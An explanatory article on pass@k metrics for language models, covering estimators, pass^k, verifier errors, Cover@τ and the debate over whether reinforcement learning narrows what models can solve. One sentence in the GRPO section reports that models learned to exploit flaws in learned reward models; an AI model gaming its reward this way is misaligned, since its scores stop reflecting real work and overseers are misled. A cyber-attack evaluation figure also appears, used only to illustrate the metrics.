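# Pass@k evaluation of language models and its relation to reinforcement learning objectives

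## What is pass@k, and how is it calculated?

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k outputs sampled from a language model solves a problem, averaged over a set of problems. Researchers use it mostly for tasks where a program can check the answer, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems with a known result. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@100 is closer to a measure of what the model can produce at all, given enough samples and a way to identify correct answers.

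Pass@k has become important in the study of reinforcement learning, a family of training methods where a model generates outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. In its usual form, this training raises the chance that a single output succeeds, which is pass@1. Pass@100 may not rise with pass@1, and can even fall. The same calculation applies when the "success" is an unwanted output, such as a harmful answer that appears once in ten thousand samples.

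### Samples, verifiers and the success probability

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs on the same prompt therefore usually give different outputs, and each complete output is called a sample. The software divides the model's raw token scores by a setting called temperature before turning them into probabilities, so raising the temperature spreads the draws over more tokens and makes the samples more varied. Many evaluations also use nucleus sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and draws only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total, often 0.95.

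The verifier is the check that determines whether a sample counts as a success. For code, it is normally a set of unit tests, which run the generated function on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer with the known answer. Verifiers make mistakes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. They add that these lucky guesses become a bigger problem as k grows, since one is enough for the problem to count as solved.

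The model, prompt, sampling settings and verifier together determine the probability p that one sample succeeds. This probability varies greatly from prompt to prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, shows three programming problems for which the model's p was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is the average of that quantity over the prompts:

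pass@k = average over prompts of [1 − (1 − p)^k]

For a benchmark made of just those three Codex problems, the formula gives these values.

| Problem | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.9 | 0.900 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| p = 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.394 |
| pass@k (average) | 0.358 | 0.631 | 0.798 |

Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging. Putting the average success rate of 0.358 into the formula with k = 10 gives 0.988 instead of 0.631. Using the average treats all three problems as equally hard, when the model fails one of them 199 times in 200.

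Samples are easy to keep independent when the model only writes text, because each one starts from the same prompt. This is harder with agents, systems in which a model acts on files, databases or websites, because one attempt may change the conditions for the next. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore adds to the standard formulas the condition that earlier attempts must leave the external state unchanged for later ones.

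The best sampling temperature depends on k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. A higher temperature makes the typical sample somewhat worse but the samples more diverse, which helps pass@100 because only one of the hundred samples has to be correct. A pass@k score therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

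### Origins in code generation

Pass@k comes from research on program synthesis. Much of the earlier work had scored generated code by its textual similarity to a reference solution, which is a poor measure because two programs can look different and do the same thing. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) ran the programs instead. Their system translated pseudocode into C++ by proposing up to 100 candidate translations for each line and searching for a combination that passed the tests. They reported a "success rate at B", the fraction of test examples for which the system found an accepted program within B trials. The rate was 25.6% for the single most likely translation and 44.7% with a budget of 100 trials.

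This quantity resembles pass@k, and later papers credit it as the source, but the two are not quite the same. The trials were successive steps of a search that started with the most probable program and worked down, so they were not independent draws and the formula above does not apply to them.

Chen and colleagues developed the version of pass@k now in general use. They wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each, by hand because the public code they had trained the model on already contained solutions to existing problems. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Yue and colleagues later extended the metric from code to all tasks with verifiable answers.

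### Estimating pass@k from a finite number of samples

Since p isn't known exactly, pass@k has to be estimated from samples. The simplest method is to draw k samples per problem and record whether any of them passed. This is correct on average, but the estimate varies a lot between runs because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues therefore drew more samples than they needed (n = 200, for k up to 100), counted the number c that passed, and calculated the estimate from all n samples.

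Imagine picking k of the n samples at random without putting any back. There are C(n, k) ways to do this, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of these selections, C(n − c, k) consist entirely of failures. The share of selections with at least one success is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and this is the estimator for one problem. The benchmark score is its average over problems. If fewer than k samples failed, every possible selection contains a success and the estimate is 1.

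The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its expected value equals the true 1 − (1 − p)^k. Any k of the n samples are themselves k independent draws from the model, so each selection contains a success with that probability. Averaging over all the selections keeps the expected value the same and removes much of the noise. The proof in the Codex paper is algebraic. The count c follows a binomial distribution, and (1 − p)^k factors out of the expected value of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). The remaining sum is the total probability of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which is 1.

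If c = 2 of n = 10 samples passed, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five samples, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain only failures. The pass@5 estimate is therefore 1 − 56/252 ≈ 0.778.

A tempting shortcut is to estimate p by c/n and put it into the original formula. Here that gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5 = 0.672, which is much lower. The difference is easiest to see by writing both failure probabilities as products:

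- without replacement: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 = 0.222
- shortcut: 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 × 8/10 = 0.328

The shortcut is equivalent to drawing five samples from the pool of ten and putting each one back before the next draw, so the same failure can be drawn several times. Five fresh samples from the model would not repeat in this way.

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the curve 1 − (1 − p)^k rises steeply when p is small and then flattens. When c/n is below p, the estimate falls by more than it would rise if c/n were above p by the same amount. For example, if p = 0.5 and n = k = 2, the true value is 0.75. Zero, one and two successes occur with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The plug-in estimates for these outcomes are 0, 0.75 and 1, so their expected value is 0.625. The unbiased estimator gives 0, 1 and 1, with an expected value of 0.75.

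Chen and colleagues report that this error does not fully disappear even when n is more than five times k. It shrinks as n grows, so a model can appear to improve merely because it was sampled more often. Published evaluations use different values of n. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on code benchmarks, notes that the evaluation of the StarCoder model used n = 200 for open-source models but n = 20 for models accessed through a paid interface. With the unbiased estimator, a smaller n makes a score noisier but does not lower it on average.

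The binomial coefficients can be very large (C(200, 100) is about 9 × 10^58), so in practice one computes the ratio as a running product of fractions, as in the example above. Also, k cannot exceed n, so 200 samples cannot be used to estimate pass@1000 directly.

### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Two models with the same accuracy can perform quite differently under repeated sampling. Suppose one model has p = 0.5 on every problem in a benchmark, while another has p = 1 on half the problems and p = 0 on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first model's pass@10 is 1 − 0.5^10 ≈ 0.999. The second model's pass@10 is still 0.5, because more attempts don't change the outcome on problems it always or never solves.

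The distribution of p across prompts determines the whole pass@k curve, and pass@1 is the mean of that distribution. A benchmark table that lists only single-sample accuracy could therefore describe either model or anything in between.

### Pass^k, best-of-N and majority voting

Several other quantities also start from repeated samples, and papers do not always keep them apart.

Pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k samples succeed, which for one prompt is p^k. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed it for work such as customer service, where each attempt may serve a different customer and a later success doesn't make up for an earlier failure. The same counting argument gives the unbiased estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k). Pass^k equals pass@k at k = 1, but the two can diverge as k grows. The model with p = 0.5 on every problem, which had a high pass@10, has a pass^10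 of about 0.001, while the model that always solves the same half of the problems has a pass^10 of 0.5.

In the retail tasks of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If p had been 0.61 for every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%. The success probabilities must therefore have varied across tasks, with the agent completing some tasks nearly every time. Newer models also show a gap between pass@k and pass^k. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash had a pass@3 of 0.542 and a pass^3 of 0.312 on one group of 48 tasks, so it solved 11 of the tasks on some attempts but not others.

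Best-of-N means drawing N samples, choosing one by some score, and grading only that one. Pass@k is the limiting case in which a correct sample is always chosen if there is one, so best-of-N can at most equal pass@N. The gap can be large. Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct functions, and found at least one working program among 100 samples for 77.5% of problems. When they instead picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it worked for 44.5% of problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample.

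Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the samples. It needs no verifier, but it helps only when the correct answer is the model's most frequent one. If a model gives the correct answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more samples make majority voting more likely to choose the wrong answer, even as pass@k approaches 1.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

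Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the verifier from evaluation to provide rewards during training. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a family of openly released models, introduced the name for a final stage of fine-tuning. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), whose first model, R1-Zero, learned from rule-based rewards alone. It was rewarded for matching the known answer in mathematics, passing test cases in code and, less importantly, formatting its output correctly. During training, its pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With majority voting, the trained model scored 86.7%.

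In its simplest form the reward r is 1 if the verifier accepts the output and 0 if it does not. The objective is the expected reward,

J = average over prompts of E[r]

where the expectation runs over outputs sampled from the model. For a single prompt, the expected reward is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Averaged over prompts, that is pass@1. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, make the identity explicit: with a binary reward at the end and no discount for length, the expected return is the success probability, and they define pass@1 accuracy as exactly that. The identity concerns the training prompts and the sampling settings used in training. Extra terms, such as a reward for formatting, loosen it somewhat.

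To increase J, a training algorithm needs the gradient of p with respect to the model's parameters. It cannot differentiate through unit tests, but it can use the fact that this gradient equals the expected value of r × ∇log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives output y to prompt x. The algorithm estimates the gradient by sampling outputs, called rollouts, and scoring them. It then adjusts the parameters to make the successful rollouts more probable. This is REINFORCE, the most basic policy gradient method. In this form, the estimate is noisy, and failed rollouts contribute nothing to it.

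The standard improvement is to subtract a baseline from each reward, so that a rollout counts for as much as it beats or falls short of expectations. The difference is the rollout's "advantage". An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each with the others:

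advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Clipping limits how much an update can gain by changing a rollout's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The original experiments used groups of 64 rollouts and a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16 and rule-based rewards, because its developers had seen models learn to exploit flaws in learned reward models. Recent work still uses GRPO with binary verifier rewards, for example *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).

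Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts for a prompt are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If only 1 of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87 and each wrong rollout has −0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *RePO* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of the method on very easy and very hard problems, where the group provides no signal.

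*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) shows that dividing by the standard deviation also makes GRPO's gradient a biased estimate of the gradient of pass@1. Leaving aside the clipping and the penalty, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√p) on each prompt instead of p. A small gain in p then counts about five times as much on a prompt with p = 0.01 as on one with p = 0.5. The most popular RLVR algorithm therefore maximises an objective closely related to pass@1, but not pass@1 itself. This objective still rises whenever p rises and depends only on the success of single samples, so it differs from pass@1 in how it weighs prompts against each other.

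Expected reward J counts equal gains in p equally, so raising p from 0 to 0.1 on one prompt adds as much to J as raising it from 0.9 to 1 on another. The first change raises pass@10 on its prompt by 0.65 and the second by almost nothing, which is why some researchers have derived gradients for pass@k itself. This difference is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' report that models trained with RLVR beat their base models at small k and fell behind them at large k.

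## What does rising success over many samples show?

Whether a base model's lead at large k matters depends on why it succeeds. The model may be able to solve the problem but rarely find the right approach. It may instead have guessed the right answer, or given a wrong one that the verifier accepted.

### How pass@k grows with k

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured pass@k with up to 10,000 independent samples per problem, on tasks ranging from school mathematics to competitive programming. They stopped at 250 samples per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from GitHub code repositories, because each attempt was a long session with editing tools.

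| Model and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@k at the largest k |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (k = 250) |
| Gemma-2B on CodeContests (competitive programming) | 0.02% | 7.1% (k = 10,000) |
| Pythia-160M on MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.27% | 57% (k = 10,000) |

The best single-attempt system on SWE-bench Lite at the time scored 43%. Pythia-160M, a very small model, answered MATH problems incorrectly more than 99% of the time, yet it reached the right answer at least once on over half of them. But none of the Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

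Repeated sampling could also be cheaper than using a better model. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39.

Newer models also improve with repeated sampling, though on hard problems the gains can shrink early. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% after one run to 46% after 32. Going from one run to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 added only 1.5, and Epoch AI estimated that the share would level off below 50%. It then gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten unsolved problems, and GPT-5 solved none of them.

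Those ten problems could still have a p above zero. Epoch AI gives the example of a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Then p is 1/1,024, and the model needs about 709 samples for an even chance of at least one success. If all ten problems had been like this, there would still have been a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 extra samples was correct.

Such a ceiling also applies only to the system tested. ChatGPT Agent's score rose from 27% to 49% over 16 runs, and it solved 14 problems that no other system in the comparison had solved, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* later reported a pass@10 of 38% for GPT-5.4 on the benchmark's hardest tier. One of those ten runs solved a problem that no model had solved before.

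### Why the average improves so slowly

On a single problem where each sample succeeds with probability p, each additional sample multiplies the probability that all samples have failed by 1 − p, so that probability falls exponentially. Brown and colleagues found a slower decline across whole benchmarks, where −log(pass@k) fell roughly as a power of k. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore reduced it by about the same proportion. When pass@k is high, −log(pass@k) almost equals the share of problems still unsolved.

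Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how both patterns can hold. They confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each problem, and traced the power law to the spread of p across problems. Problems with a high p are solved almost at once. After many samples, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a tiny p, and their number falls very slowly.

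The calculation is short if p follows a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Its density is

f(p) = p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. If a is below 1, the density piles up near p = 0. The expected share of problems still unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)^k:

U(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

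The second step works because multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1. The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b) / Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Substituting this gives

U(k) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

For large k, the second bracket approaches k^(−a), so

U(k) ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

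The exponent depends only on a, which controls how many problems have p near zero. The other parameter, b, affects only the constant factor.

With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the constant is Γ(1.5) / Γ(1) ≈ 0.886. The approximation gives 0.886 / √100 ≈ 8.9% of problems unsolved at k = 100 and 0.886 / √10,000 ≈ 0.9% at k = 10,000. The table uses the exact formula and adds a benchmark with the same pass@1 of one third, in which every problem is equally hard.

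| k | Unsolved, p from Beta(0.5, 1) | Unsolved, every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 8.8% | practically 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.9% | practically 0 |

A rough calculation also shows where the power law comes from. Under Beta(0.5, 1), the share of problems with p below x is √x, so 10% of problems have p below 0.01 and 1% have p below 0.0001. The problems still unsolved after k samples are mainly those with p below about 1/k, and their share is about √(1/k), or k^(−0.5).

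Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, −log(pass@k) follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(a − 1), regardless of the rest of the distribution. If every problem has a p above some fixed minimum, −log(pass@k) falls exponentially instead. On 128 MATH problems, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.194 for the smallest Pythia model to 0.370 for the largest. By those fits, halving −log(pass@k) takes about 36 times as many samples with the smallest model and 6.5 times as many with the largest.

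The smooth rise of pass@k is therefore partly a property of the benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers create the necessary spread by choosing problems of varied difficulty, and that researchers may also give power laws more attention than less striking patterns. Every sample is a fresh draw from the same distribution, so the rise doesn't mean that the model learns from one sample to the next.

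If p is exactly zero on some problems, pass@k levels off at the share of problems where p is above zero. A few dozen runs are too few to tell whether p is zero or just very small on the unsolved problems, so Epoch AI left open whether GPT-5's curve would keep rising very slowly. Researchers can also fit a distribution to p to forecast pass@k for larger k, and they have extended this approach to the rates of harmful outputs.

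### Guessing

On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing succeeds with probability p = 1/4, so its pass@k is 1 − (3/4)^k. This is 25% for one try, 94% for ten and 99.7% for twenty. A high pass@20 on such a test is therefore almost no evidence of a model's ability.

The same thing can happen when the model writes its own answer. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) looked at a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 samples. Guessing uniformly at random among the 30 values would give a pass@k of 0.97 with only 100 samples.

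How much luck can inflate a score depends on how easy the answers are to guess. FrontierMath answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so Epoch AI puts the success rate of guessing at about zero. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so guessing uniformly at random would solve 40% of the problems with 512 samples and 87% with 2,048.

However, models do not guess uniformly. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed 60% of the layers from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the pruned model had a pass@512 of zero on the 2026 AIME. So the uniform-guessing calculation can overstate how much of a real model's score is luck.

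Reading the model's reasoning is a more direct check. Brown and colleagues graded 105 chains of thought (the working a model writes before its answer) from Llama-3-8B-Instruct samples with answers that matched the key for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Over 90% were sound. On problems the model solved at most 10% of the time, 11 of 15 were sound, one was not, and three came from a problem with a wrong answer in the key. This is decent evidence that the model was not just guessing on GSM8K, though the hardest group contained only five problems. Researchers still disagree about what such checks show in the dispute over RLVR.

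### Verifier errors

The faulty GSM8K problem shows how a verifier can reward the weaker model when the answer key is wrong. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's incorrect answer in 10,000 tries, but the 8-billion-parameter model sometimes did, so the smaller model had the higher pass@k on that problem.

Even rare false positives, meaning wrong outputs that pass the check, can inflate pass@k when k is large. Suppose a model cannot solve a programming problem, but 1% of its samples are wrong programs that pass the tests. Its measured pass@100 is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

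Drawing more samples does not make an accepted output more likely to be correct. If a sample is correct with probability p and a false positive with probability f, the first accepted sample is correct with probability p / (p + f), however many samples it takes to find one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this limits what resampling can achieve with any amount of computation. On two sets of Python problems with limited tests, they found a strong correlation between a model's single-sample accuracy and its false positive rate. They concluded that no number of samples would let a weak model match the single-sample accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

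*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but both can be true if they concern different proportions. For example, a strong model might be right 80% of the time, with 30% of its wrong outputs passing the tests, while a weak model is right 20% of the time, with 10% of its wrong outputs passing. The strong model's errors would be three times as likely to pass, but only 7% of its accepted outputs would be wrong, compared with 29% for the weak model, because the weak model makes many more errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also warns that adding more language models as judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges share blind spots.

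Some tests are also inconsistent. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had test suites that could pass or fail the same program on different runs, although removing these problems changed their results little. Tests can also reject correct programs, which lowers pass@k. In CodeContests, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

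### Sampling settings and very large k

At any positive temperature, a model gives every possible text some probability, unless nucleus sampling or a similar cut-off removes the unlikely tokens. Without a cut-off, pass@k approaches 1 on every problem as k goes to infinity. The same is true of a program that outputs random text, so the limit provides no information about the model.

At practical values of k, pass@k still depends on the sampling settings. A higher temperature can raise pass@k at large k without any change to the model, so a comparison at one fixed temperature may favour whichever model that temperature suits. The limit on output length also matters. When Song and Zheng raised it from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens for a lightly pruned version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the number of AIME problems the model solved within 2,048 samples rose from 29 to all 30.

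Song and Zheng's main experiments give reason for caution about pass@k at very large k. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B contains many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. Song and Zheng deleted half the experts without retraining the model. Averaged over four mathematics and coding benchmarks, the model kept 92.8% of its original pass@1 and 100.6% of its pass@k at the largest k (2,048 samples for mathematics and 512 for code). For GLM-4.7-Flash, the figures were 75.8% and 100.4%.

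After 80% of its experts were removed, the Qwen model solved 235 of the 272 problems in the Minerva mathematics benchmark, up from 226. It solved 23 problems that the original model had missed and missed 14 that the original had solved. Song and Zheng caution that differences in grading affect this comparison, and deleting four fifths of the experts is unlikely to have taught the model any mathematics. The damage was obvious in the number of samples it needed. On the AIME, the original model reached 90% of its final pass@k with 20 samples per problem. The pruned model needed 1,319 samples to reach the same level, and about 60 times as many tokens.

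Song and Zheng interpret such results as showing that the model keeps the ability but needs more samples to produce a correct answer. One could also conclude that pass@2048 is too insensitive to detect serious damage. Both views imply that two models can tie at very large k without being equally capable in practice.

### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose a metric called Cover@τ, the share of problems on which p is at least τ. It distinguishes the two models from earlier with a pass@1 of 0.5. The model with p = 0.5 on every problem has a Cover@0.2 of 1 and a Cover@0.8 of 0, while the model that always solves the same half of the problems scores 0.5 on both.

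Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds. For one problem, 1 − (1 − p)^k is the integral of its own slope, k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), from τ = 0 to τ = p. Averaging over problems gives

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The weights form a Beta(1, k) distribution, whose mean is 1 / (k + 1). At k = 1, all thresholds count equally, so pass@1 is the average of Cover@τ. At k = 100, the mean threshold is about 1%, so pass@100 depends mostly on whether the model solves a problem at least occasionally.

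The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several reinforcement learning methods and tested it on a Reasoning Gym calculus task. GRPO had the highest pass@1 (59.7%) and the highest Cover@0.2 (66.0%). But its Cover@0.8 was 48.7%, compared with 55.7% for PPO and 56.3% for KL-Cov, a method intended to keep the model's outputs varied. On a set of probability problems unlike those used in training, the untrained model had the best pass@k at large k, but its Cover@τ dropped sharply once τ reached 0.025.

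Cover@τ removes lucky guesses only if τ is above the success rate of guessing. A random guesser on four-option questions has p = 0.25 and would get a perfect Cover@0.2. The metric also does not correct for a verifier that keeps accepting the same wrong answer. By design, it gives no credit for rare successes, which is a drawback for anyone who has a reliable verifier and can draw many samples.

### Stating the uncertainty

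In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) object that pass@k gives unstable rankings when evaluators can do only a few runs, and they recommend a Bayesian estimate of the success probability p instead. The evaluator starts with a prior distribution for p and updates it with the observed results. With a uniform prior, c successes in n samples give a mean estimate of (c + 1) / (n + 2), together with a credible interval, a range that contains p with a stated probability. Ranking models by this mean gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. The method adds the interval and a rule against declaring a winner while two models' intervals overlap.

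A comparison of Bayesian and pass@k rankings of 11 models on four mathematics competitions measured how many runs each ranking took to settle into the order obtained after 80 runs. On one competition, the Bayesian ranking took about 27 runs on average and the pass@k rankings about 49. On two others, the pass@k rankings often never settled.

This comparison favours the Bayesian method because the reference ranking was based on average accuracy. It shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to rank models by single-sample accuracy, but it does not test how well pass@k measures the number of problems a model can solve in 100 tries.

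The uniform prior is a poor choice for that question because it treats p as equally likely in advance to fall between 0.9 and 1 as between 0 and 0.1. After ten failures in ten tries, it still implies a 90% chance of at least one success in the next 100. With a Beta(0.5, 1) prior, which puts more weight near zero, the chance is 69%. The data alone don't determine the answer in such cases, so any estimate at large k depends heavily on assumptions about hard problems.

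An evaluation can also combine a minimum success rate with a measure of uncertainty. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates how many prompts have a success probability above a chosen threshold, and draws each new sample from the prompt whose result is least certain. In one run, an agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was 6.

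### Which metric suits which use

A user benefits from a higher pass@k only if they can recognise a correct sample. A mathematician writing proofs in the formal language Lean can check each one automatically, so they benefit from every gain in pass@k. A developer with good unit tests benefits nearly as much.

Without a way to check which answers are correct, extra samples soon add little. Brown and colleagues drew samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and compared pass@k with three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, a separate reward model that scored each sample, and a combination of the two. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the accuracy of the selection method that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For someone who asks a chatbot a single question and can't check the reply, the chance of getting a correct answer is pass@1.

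Pass^k is the better measure when every attempt has to work. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*, the test of data analysis agents, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best agent reached 0.111. Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) labels GPT-4o's pass^8 on τ-bench as pass@8, although the figure is lower than the pass@1 beside it and pass@8 cannot be lower than pass@1.

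Both metrics change if attempts are not independent. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) considers repeated trials that share a hidden condition, such as a server fault, and so tend to succeed or fail together. Pass^k is then higher than it would be for independent trials with the same single-attempt success rate. By the same reasoning, pass@k is lower.

The same result can look very different under each of these metrics. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. The model finished the attack in three of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table applies the formulas to those counts, treating the attempts as independent.

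| Metric | Result for 3 successes in 10 attempts |
|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.30 |
| pass@5 | 0.92 |
| pass@10 | 1 |
| pass^2 | 0.07 |
| pass^5 | 0 |
| Cover@0.2 | solved |
| Cover@0.5 | not solved |
| Bayesian estimate of p, uniform prior | 0.33 (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.61) |

A majority vote does not apply because an attack produces no final answer to vote on. The pass@10 of 1 means only that at least one of the ten attempts succeeded. Pass@5 is more relevant to an attacker who can try repeatedly and see when an attempt has worked, provided that a failed attempt does not make the next one less likely to succeed. The result is close to zero for someone who needs the model to succeed every time.

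AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The estimate of pass@1 rose from 0.3 to 0.6. The newer version's credible interval, 0.31 to 0.83, overlaps with the earlier one, so under Hariri and colleagues' rule these counts alone would not establish that the newer version was better.

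## Do models trained by reinforcement learning fall behind their base models when both get many tries?

In most published tests they do. Other groups have since repeated the result that Yue and colleagues reported in April 2025, and a few have found exceptions. The dispute over what it means involves three different claims:

- The pass@k curves cross, so the base model solves more problems at large k.
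- The trained model solves nothing that its base model could not already solve.
- Reinforcement learning cannot give a language model an ability it lacked.

These claims need different evidence. The curves can cross even when the trained model solves some new problems, as long as it stops solving a larger number of old ones. Even if current training methods never produced a new solution, a better method might.

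### The original comparison

Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other groups had trained and released. Their main mathematics models were Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH problems. They added two models with unusually high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B. (DAPO is a variant of GRPO that skips groups in which every rollout gets the same reward.) They tested these models on six benchmarks, from GSM8K up to the 2024 AIME.

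For code, they compared two trained models with their starting points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, and also tested one pair on two easier benchmarks. They trained a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on geometry problems with diagrams.

Both models in each pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples. The temperature was 0.6, nucleus sampling kept the top 95% of probability, and outputs were limited to 16,384 tokens (32,000 for the larger code model). Most of the mathematics benchmarks used 128 samples per problem, and the small AIME and AMC sets used 1,024.

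The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on the AIME and still lost the lead. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern. The code result is harder to attribute to luck, because a guessed program is much less likely to pass every unit test than a short guessed numerical answer is to be right.

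Each curve is noisiest at its largest k. Yue and colleagues drew only that many samples per problem, so the estimate for each problem at that point is 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. But a 9-point lead on Minerva's 272 problems is about 24 problems, which is more than sampling noise would likely produce.

The base model stayed ahead at large k even when Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were about as unpredictable, measured by entropy, as the base model's. They did this because training makes a model's outputs less varied, so a temperature of 0.6 might favour the base model. The higher temperature improved the trained model's pass@k slightly.

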